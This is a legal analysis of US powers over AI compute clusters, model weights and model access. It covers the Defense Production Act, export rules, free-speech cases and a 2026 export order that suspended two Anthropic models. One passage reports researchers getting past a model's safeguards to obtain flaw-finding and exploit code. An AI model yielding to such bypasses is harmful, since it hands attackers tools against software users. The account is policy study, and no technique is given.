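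Critics argued that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The survey calls both arguments legally dubious. Section 705 lets the government collect information, and a company that reports its plans can still carry them out. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, and officials now use the Act for pandemics and natural disasters.

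A narrower, stronger objection is that BIS's earlier data requests each covered an industry at one point in time, while the order required continuing reports with no end date. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would intrude on American businesses. The survey notes that his remark is not binding, but it shows that the 2023 use was unusual. The Supreme Court's two vaccine decisions suggest that this unusual use would have counted against the government.

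A court could have upheld the reports on clusters and doubted those on red-teaming. The number and location of large clusters concern industrial capacity, which is what the Act is for. A test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent is harder to connect with supply, unless the military plans to buy the model and needs to know that it is safe.

No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished a formal rule on reporting. The revocation did not affect Section 705, but most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. Any new reporting order under Section 705 would need a current extension.

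The Act's other main power, in Title I, lets the President allocate scarce materials and make companies put defence contracts first. Some writers have suggested that the government could allocate chips only to AI developers that meet its safety requirements, or order developers that don't to prioritise other work. LawAI called this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and officials used the priority power during the pandemic to increase production of masks and ventilators. The survey's short answer on whether existing laws could support a full AI licensing system was "no".

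### One cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose an American company builds a cluster of 100,000 H200 chips in Texas. The cluster's total TPP is about 1.58 billion, or 132 times the threshold in the November rule. It could do 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, though a real training run would take longer.

*Sale.* Nvidia can sell the chips to the company without BIS's permission, as the Ohio company could sell its fermenter to a Texas brewery, as long as Nvidia does not know that the buyer plans to smuggle them abroad. The government could use Title I to put a military order for chips ahead of this one, delaying the cluster without judging whether it is dangerous. On the health-and-safety ground, ordinary rules on electrical equipment apply.

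Section 705, if in force, is the best existing basis for a federal requirement to report the cluster. The company would probably have had to report it under the 2023 order, since the chips can do about 2 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A one-off survey of all large clusters would be more likely to survive a court challenge than permanent registration. A state could create a permanent register under its police power if its legislature passed a law giving public safety as the reason. Neither a federal nor a state register would by itself let an official refuse permission to build.

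*Renting to a foreign customer.* If a Chinese company rents 10,000 of the chips over the internet, the November rule does not apply. The same rental from a data centre in Malaysia could require a licence, so the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States. Americans still need a licence to support certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence work, and BIS defines support to include any service that the provider knows may help. The Texas company would therefore need a licence if it knew that its customer was designing a missile, but not merely because the customer was Chinese.

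The President could go further under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by declaring an emergency over foreign use of American computing and prohibiting the transactions involved. That would fit the Act's text better than the tariffs imposed under it did, because the Act lets him block and prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest. The health-and-safety ground adds little here, because a model trained for a foreign customer is no more likely to hurt people in the United States than one trained for an American customer.

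Suppose officials want to stop the company from training a model that they fear will help people make biological weapons. ECRA does not cover the training unless the work involves a foreign transfer or falls under the rules on weapons support. The emergency powers require a foreign interest. An order under Title I to work on something else would be an attempt to use a supply law to prevent production, and after the steel seizure case the President could not rely on his own authority. Federal health-and-safety law does not help either, because EPA's power over imminent hazards covers chemicals and OSHA's covers workplaces. State officials could close the building over a fire risk, but they would need a statute to act against the model.

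### Chips cause harm only through what people run on them

To fill this gap on the health-and-safety ground, a legislature would have to explain how a cluster injures people. The direct dangers, such as fire or exhaust from backup generators, are the same as at any other data center. The danger that worries officials involves several steps. A developer trains a model on the chips, the model becomes able to do something harmful, someone uses it for that purpose or it acts harmfully without being told to, and people get hurt. The size of the cluster is evidence only about the first two steps.

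Gupta and Reddie dispute the link between computing power and danger. They report that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. Ukraine's military uses small models on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as a single H200 chip. Researchers have also published *Zhousidun*, a Chinese-made set of images for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied warships. A limit on large clusters would not cover any of these cases.

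This evidence shows that a small amount of computing power can be dangerous, but not that a large amount adds no danger. Gupta and Reddie themselves describe research that found models improved fairly predictably as developers increased computing power and data together. A very large cluster is therefore some evidence that its owner can build a very capable general model. It is poor evidence that the model will help make a weapon, since the owner may use the same chips to improve product recommendations.

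The link to injury matters less on the security ground, where BIS only has to show that restricting the export of an H200 serves ECRA's policy, for example because the chip would add significantly to a rival's military potential. But BIS made an exception for recommender systems in the November rule, acknowledging that computing power alone is a crude guide. The low threshold also cannot stop the small military systems that Gupta and Reddie describe, because a buyer could run them on a few uncontrolled chips.

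Existing safety laws suggest when a court might accept a threshold based on chips. The chemical security programme, for instance, selected sites mainly by the quantity of dangerous chemicals they held. But chlorine is dangerous as soon as it leaks, whereas a cluster is more like a fermenter, which the pathogen law does not regulate, although it does regulate the microbe inside.

Registration needs the least proof, because regulators use the size of a cluster only to decide where to look. A law requiring owners of large clusters to report their training runs would give regulators evidence for a later decision, like the monitoring Justice Stevens suggested in the benzene case. Reporting would cost fairly little for a company that has bought 100,000 chips.

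Stopping a training run is a much heavier burden, so a regulator would need evidence about the model. Developers can test a model partway through training, and the regulator could require these tests and act if, for instance, the unfinished model gave correct instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. The regulator would then be making a finding about the model and could enforce it by ordering the company to switch off the chips.

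## Applying the grounds to model weights

A regulator that regulates the model instead of the chips has to control a computer file. Suppose the Texas company uses its 100,000 H200 chips to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 35 days at the cluster's theoretical peak. If the model has a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, the file is two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An employee could copy it in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

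### Product or information?

A company can detect missing plutonium by weighing its stock, but checking its inventory won't reveal that someone has copied its model weights, because copying leaves the original in place. The copy works as well as the original, its holder can send it to any country, and the developer cannot recall it as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, but a person who has the weights can remove that training more easily than a customer who uses the model through the developer's website.

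The law has no settled category for model weights. They resemble a product because a computer uses them to do work, and people don't read them to learn their author's views. They also resemble information because they are numbers that researchers publish and study. A government can usually require a licence for a dangerous product, but it has much less power over information, especially once someone has published it.

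How weights are classified matters even inside one company. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, so a company that gives its weights to a foreign engineer in the United States has exported them if they are treated as technology, but not if they are treated as object code. When BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, it had to exempt the employees of companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries.

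### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first American export control on model weights. BIS issued it in the last week of President Biden's term. The rule relied on ECRA and cited the policy tests on both military potential and technological leadership.

BIS reasoned that a hostile state can often find or reconstruct a model's design and supporting code, but that these are useless without the weights. The state cannot train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips, which BIS already controlled, so it would have to steal or buy finished ones. BIS feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use them to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. One leak could be enough, because a terrorist group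 with a copy might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and nobody could stop it from passing the copy on.

BIS also wrote that the rule would reduce risks to "public safety", though ECRA gave it little power to do that at home.

The rule added category 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of *closed* models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training used at least 10^26 operations. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model, counted towards the total, but collecting training data did not.

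BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies around the world already stored weaker models and foreign developers already offered them, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier. This was a forecast about a class of models, and BIS acknowledged that the number of operations was only a proxy for what a model could do. OSHA could not have regulated benzene on that basis because it had to find a significant risk, which ECRA does not require.

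Whether a company needed a licence depended on where the recipient was based and where it would keep the weights.

| Who would receive the weights | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| A company based in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries, storing them anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo | No licence, if the company met BIS's security conditions |
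| Any other company, storing them in a partner country | A licence, which BIS would normally grant |
| Any other company outside the partner countries, or any company in an embargoed country or Macau | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| The public, through open release | Nothing |
| Customers using the model over the internet | Nothing new |

The partner countries were mostly in Europe, with others such as Japan, Canada and Australia. BIS attached security conditions even there, because it thought weights could be stolen in an allied country with good export controls. It wanted to let companies store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict protection. Companies had until January 2026 to put the measures in place, eight months longer than they had for the rest of the rule. This kind of control regulates how a recipient guards an item as well as who gets it,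 much as the pathogen law does with laboratories.

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. If a developer in Malaysia trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips and then fine-tuned it on uncontrolled ones, the weights remained subject to the rule.

### Why BIS exempted open weights

A model has *open weights* if its developer lets the public download them. BIS did not restrict these models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the models and test their safety, and small companies could build products such as translation tools for particular languages. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time.

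The Texas company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a company in Brazil, and BIS would normally have refused it. But the exemption would have let the Texas company post the same file without a licence on a public website, where the Brazilian company and the Chinese army could both download it. BIS responded that developers kept their most advanced models closed anyway. That was a reasonable description of the market in January 2025, but the exemption left BIS with no power to stop a developer that decided to publish its weights.

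Open releases would also have moved the threshold. BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose the Texas company published its model and it became the best open one. Closed models trained with less than about 3 × 10^26 operations would then have dropped out of the category. Anyone could also have fine-tuned the published weights with up to a quarter as many operations again, about 7.5 × 10^25, and kept the result private without bringing it under control. (The allowance was never less than 2 × 10^25.)

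Exempting models weaker than the best free one was sound, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the exemption meant that the developer most willing to publish, including a Chinese one, would have determined which of everyone else's models were controlled.

### Suspended in 2025, repealed in 2026

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Neither complaint was specific to weights. Much of the criticism had been about the worldwide limits on chips, although some AI companies supported the rule.

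BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule before its formal repeal, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that category 4E091 had "effectively been removed". Legally, the category remained in force, because a regulation stands until the agency repeals it, and officials can withdraw a promise not to enforce.

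That uncertainty lasted 18 months, until the interim rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It repealed the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said was "never" enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS deleted category 4E091, along with the rule on foreign-trained weights and the licence exception that carried the security conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that some provisions on chips survive.

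The control list therefore no longer has a category for model weights. Unpublished weights from an American company are still subject to the EAR's general rules, so the company needs a licence to send them to certain embargoed countries, many Entity List companies or a foreign weapons programme. BIS could also send an is-informed letter about a particular model, or restore the category without asking for public comment first.

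### Published information and the encryption cases

The EAR do not apply to most *published* technology and software, which broadly means technology and software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Journal articles and free downloads count. This is why American scientists can usually publish their work without asking BIS. BIS used the same definition to exempt open weights.

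BIS could narrow the exclusion because it is part of a regulation. Officials have already made an exception for encryption software, because encryption lets foreign governments and criminals hide messages from American intelligence. But BIS cannot change ECRA's statutory protection for informational materials, and it is unclear whether that protection covers model weights as it does books and films. A control on publication would also have to survive the First Amendment, and the encryption cases are the closest guide to whether it would.

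Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. He wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code. The State Department said he needed an arms export licence. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from speaking until the government permits it.

A federal trial court held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for the plaintiff, Bernstein, by two votes to one. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. The panel's reasoning is still influential but binds no court.

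*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more authority. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law, and the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement was valid, because the rules had changed.

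The script that trains a model looks much like the code in these cases, because people write it and other people learn from it. Weights resemble that code less, because an automatic process produces them and even specialists can explain only a small part of what they do.

Other courts have allowed the government to restrict files because of what the files do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it. In 2015, a federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the State Department's restrictions on online files for making guns with 3D printers. These decisions support regulating weights more strongly than *Bernstein* weighs against it, though neither concerned a general-purpose tool whose uses are mostly harmless.

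### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

American law is strictest about keeping private knowledge secret when it concerns nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act defines *Restricted Data* as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who created the information, so a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own holds Restricted Data. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". The Act makes certain disclosures a crime and lets the Attorney General ask a court to prevent them.

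The main test of this law was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had used interviews and unclassified sources to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article to show how little the secrecy achieved. The government asked Judge Robert Warren to block publication.

Judge Warren had to apply the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. That standard required the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. He barred publication of the article because, although he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, he thought it could help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also pointed out that Congress had specifically authorised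 such orders for nuclear secrets, which it had not done for the Vietnam history.

Later that year a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, so no higher court ruled on whether Judge Warren was right.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) applies only partly to model weights. Congress created the Restricted Data category for one subject, and weights are not data about nuclear weapons, except perhaps where a model has learned a secret design. A court asked to stop the release of weights would have no comparable statute to rely on. In 1979 the government could also point to actual hydrogen bomb tests, whereas the harm from a new model is usually only predicted.

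Model weights also differ from Morland's article in use. He wrote about a weapon, but most people who download a language model want help with letters or software. Congress has imposed secrecy on dual-use knowledge before, since Restricted Data covers civilian reactors as well as bombs, but it did so when the government owned most of that knowledge and nearly all the nuclear material.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare chips to fissile material and advances in AI algorithms to nuclear science. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. If their comparison is right, AI research is the counterpart of Restricted Data, and they expect the First Amendment to protect it strongly. They think classifying it would lead to the kind of prior restraint that courts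 presume unconstitutional, and that the government could defend that restraint only with hard evidence of danger.

Model weights resemble special nuclear material, such as plutonium, in that both are produced in expensive facilities and can be kept under physical security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on guarding plutonium do not restrict publication, so similar rules for weights would raise few free speech problems. But weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so an inspector cannot detect theft by checking inventory, as with plutonium.

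### Can the government require a licence to release a model?

Mark and Scher also consider *approval regulation*, under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access. They think Congress would have to pass a new statute first, partly because of the major questions doctrine. They argue that approval regulation would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

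Mark and Scher first argue that weights are not protected speech. They reason that nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, as cryptographers discuss an algorithm, so weights resemble object code, which carries instructions to a machine. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the panel's narrow ruling is better read as leaving that question open. Mark and Scher accept that training algorithms and text that people produce with a model are probably protected.

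The second argument is that the government could require licences even if weights were speech. Courts allow some licensing systems that affect speech if the rules set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to a court, and make the government justify a refusal.

ECRA would do badly on that test. Its policy standards are broad, its 30-day timeline for decisions is not mandatory, and Congress exempted its decisions from ordinary court review. A presumption of denial also puts the burden on the applicant. BIS can license fermenter exports this way because selling a fermenter is not speech. A licence for publishing weights would need procedures closer to those of a safety statute, including a public record that a judge can examine.

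A court would also ask whether the rule is *content-based*, meaning that it depends on what the speech is about. Content-based rules must pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling public interest and a rule no broader than necessary. Content-neutral rules face a milder test. A licence requirement for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations looks content-neutral, while a ban on releasing models that give instructions for biological weapons depends on the content of their answers. Mark and Scher concede that rules like this ban may face strict scrutiny. The training threshold is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it is a poorer measure of danger.

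Mark and Scher think a rule restricting open weights could still pass strict scrutiny, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher reason that open weights would similarly add to the resources of dangerous people.

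The analogy to *Holder* has a serious weakness. The law in that case covered help coordinated with a named terrorist group, and the Court stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with anybody, and nearly all who benefit are innocent. The case does support the narrower point that the government may act on a reasonable prediction of harm.

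The First Amendment may protect model weights. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned pharmacy records that companies bought to help them sell drugs, and the Supreme Court reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. Researchers learn from weights by examining them directly. Under *Corley*, a file can have some protection even if its main function is to make a computer do something.

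A court might well assume that weights have some protection and still uphold a carefully drafted rule about what the model can do. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection, so that a new regulatory system isn't struck down in its first lawsuit.

### One model at four points

The Texas company now has its two-terabyte file, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and has not published it.

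As with the cluster, neither public safety nor national security gives federal officials much power over model weights while the company keeps them on its own servers. Officials might be able to require the company to report what it holds if the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power is in force. A state legislature could require the company to register the weights or store them securely.

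A legislature could model such a statute on the pathogen law, which requires the health secretary to make a finding about each microbe. A regulator could make a similar finding about the Texas model if tests showed that it gave a novice real help in making a pathogen. The regulator could use the figure of 3 × 10^26 operations to decide which model to test, but that figure alone would not support the finding.

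The security ground is strongest for transfers to a foreign affiliate, because transfers abroad are the main subject of ECRA. Under the Diffusion Rule, the company could have sent the weights to its offices in Ireland or India without a licence if the offices met the security conditions, since the parent company is American. BIS would normally have refused a licence for an office in Shanghai.

Now that category 4E091 is gone, the offices in Ireland and India generally need no licence. The Shanghai office needs one only if a general rule applies, for instance because the work supports a foreign weapons programme. BIS could still impose a licence requirement on this one company by sending it an is-informed letter.

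The health-and-safety ground adds little to the case for controlling transfers of model weights abroad. A copy in Dublin is no more likely to hurt Americans than the original, except that it increases the risk of theft. A U.S. state that tried to control such transfers on safety grounds would also be regulating foreign commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

Federal criminal law punishes people who break into computers or steal trade secrets, but no general federal law requires AI developers to secure their model weights. Developers have strong commercial reasons to do so, but they would not bear all the harm if stolen weights helped someone attack the public.

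BIS can require security measures as a condition of a licence or an exception, but only for weights that leave the country. The Diffusion Rule could therefore have required better security at the Dublin office than at the headquarters in Texas, where the original weights were kept.

Either ground could support a new duty to protect weights. A regulator relying on health and safety would argue that a thief could use the model to injure people, and states could enforce the duty. That argument is weaker when the likely thief is a foreign army that wants the model to plan logistics, since the theft might never hurt anyone at home. The locks, access logs and staff checks would be much the same in both cases. A statute that named both grounds would avoid the legal doubt that stopped EPA from using its accident power against attacks on chemical plants.

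This duty is also the most likely to survive in court, because the company can still publish its weights.

If the Texas company posts the weights online, the EAR's exclusion for published information applies, and BIS cannot readily stop the release. To do so, it would have to change the exclusion, persuade a court that weights are not protected informational materials, and then defend a licence requirement that lacks most of the safeguards courts expect when such a requirement restricts speech. An is-informed letter telling the company not to publish would face the same objections.

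Public safety and national security are both relevant to an open release, because domestic criminals and foreign armies can download the same file. A new statute could require the company to test the model for specific dangerous abilities before release, and let a regulator block the release if the results were bad enough. The regulator should have to show that the weights would add to what people can already do with other open models, since blocking the release would otherwise protect nobody. It would also have to decide before the release, because a later order would bind the company but not people who had already downloaded the file.

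## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Most people use an AI model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict that kind of use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control it by ordering Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

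### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for use in defending computer systems. The safeguards mattered because the underlying model was very good at finding security flaws in software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

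Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

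At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

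Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the new models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

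Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, partly lifted the licence requirement. It exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first.

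On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the technique Amazon had reported and sent blocked requests to an older model. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The power over emerging technology

One of the two legal bases Lutnick relied on was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

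The section fits a worldwide licence requirement fairly well. Congress set a minimum, a licence for embargoed countries, but no maximum.

The difficulty is that officials are supposed to identify the technology first, through an interagency process. An interim control can reasonably come before a final rule, but it is still a control on a technology that officials have identified. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process for these models and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

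Section 4817 is also about technologies, while Lutnick named two products of one company. If the ability to find and exploit software flaws is essential to national security, a competitor's model with that ability should be essential too. Congress also said BIS need not require a licence for a finished product that a company already sells generally, which describes Fable 5 well. That exception does not forbid a licence requirement, but it suggests Congress was thinking mainly of know-how.

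### The rule on military intelligence

The other basis was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick mentioned this risk in his letter without giving facts to support it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

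This rule does not easily justify a worldwide licence requirement. A Danish accountant who uses Fable 5 is not a military-intelligence officer, and Denmark is not a country of concern. The government's best answer is that BIS may also act on the risk of diversion. A Russian officer could open an account through Denmark under a false name, so a licence requirement for Russia alone would not stop him.

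But he could just as easily pose as an American, and the order didn't restrict American users. The diversion argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a licence for its own foreign employees, whose identities it knew. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick exempted them two weeks later, after the department had reviewed the "diversion risks".

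Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

Citing both provisions does not solve the problem. The emerging-technology power could support a worldwide licence if officials had properly identified the technology. The military-intelligence rule does not require this identification, but it supports a much narrower licence.

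### Is a model "technology"?

Both legal bases apply only to an item that BIS can regulate. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else. A fermenter drawing qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to build the fermenter. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI models.

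Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What BIS would control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights, and the company may need those employees to fix the flaw |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick named the models and did not mention particular answers |
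| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally applied to software used over a network |

Lutnick's order corresponds to the last row, which is the hardest to defend. The argument about dangerous answers is stronger, because an answer clearly reaches the user and might be information needed to operate a hacking tool. But it would justify blocking only those answers, not stopping a foreign lawyer from using the model to draft a contract. Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend a complete ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

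### Is using a model an export?

BIS's advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export also extended to software. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had consistently advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export, as long as the company does not transfer technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these advisory opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

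An advisory opinion is not a regulation, and an agency can change its position. Lutnick was also not punishing Anthropic for past sales, so a complaint of unfair surprise is weaker here than for the chip rentals that BIS declared illegal in November. Still, the department was telling one company that it needed a licence for something the department had publicly advised everyone else was not an export.

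The text of the regulations is a bigger obstacle. The deemed export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS said that a release must reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" does not count. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

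The government could reply by pointing to *distillation*, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. With enough answers, a foreign developer could reproduce much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights.

This is the government's best argument on the point, but it would also justify controlling object code, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out source code from it. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so the argument supports limits on suspicious accounts better than a ban on all foreign users.

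Congress's behaviour also counts against the department. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover foreign use of American software over a network. A bill can also clarify an existing power, but BIS itself had lobbied for this one. BIS's own November rule on remote access to chips attached the main licence requirement to shipments of the chips.

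The EAR's exclusion for published software could also be a problem for the government. Fable 5 would not normally count as published, because Anthropic kept its weights private. But if using the model amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had already made it available to the general public.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by Loveless, a lawyer who advises on exports, sets out the legal case for the government,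 which is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

Anthropic had helped make this case by holding back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

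Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It said that it had received only verbal evidence and that no tester had found a *universal* bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would therefore halt new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

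These objections are strong, but a later disclosure makes the government's alarm easier to understand. On 12 June the company described only the discovery of minor flaws. By the end of the month it acknowledged that the model had also written code exploiting one of them, though that does not make the flaw a cyber weapon.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why Anthropic and the government talked past each other. Anthropic was asking how much Fable 5 added to what an adversary could already do. The government may have been asking only whether the model had a dangerous ability at all. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second approach, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so this approach would give officials grounds to control nearly all of them.

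ECRA gives some support to Anthropic's question, because Congress told officials to use export controls only as far as necessary and to consider whether buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. GPT-5.5 is American, so the government could have dealt with its availability by restricting it too, but officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The government did ask OpenAI to limit the launch of a newer model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed.

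Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. His statement shows his attitude but not Lutnick's reasons, and the Amazon report gave the Commerce Department an independent reason to act.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in friendly countries also lost access, without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to develop alternatives, as happened with encryption and satellites. He also doubts that any technical fix to a model will be permanent,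 which makes it hard to say when a control like this one should end.

### The customer's lawsuit

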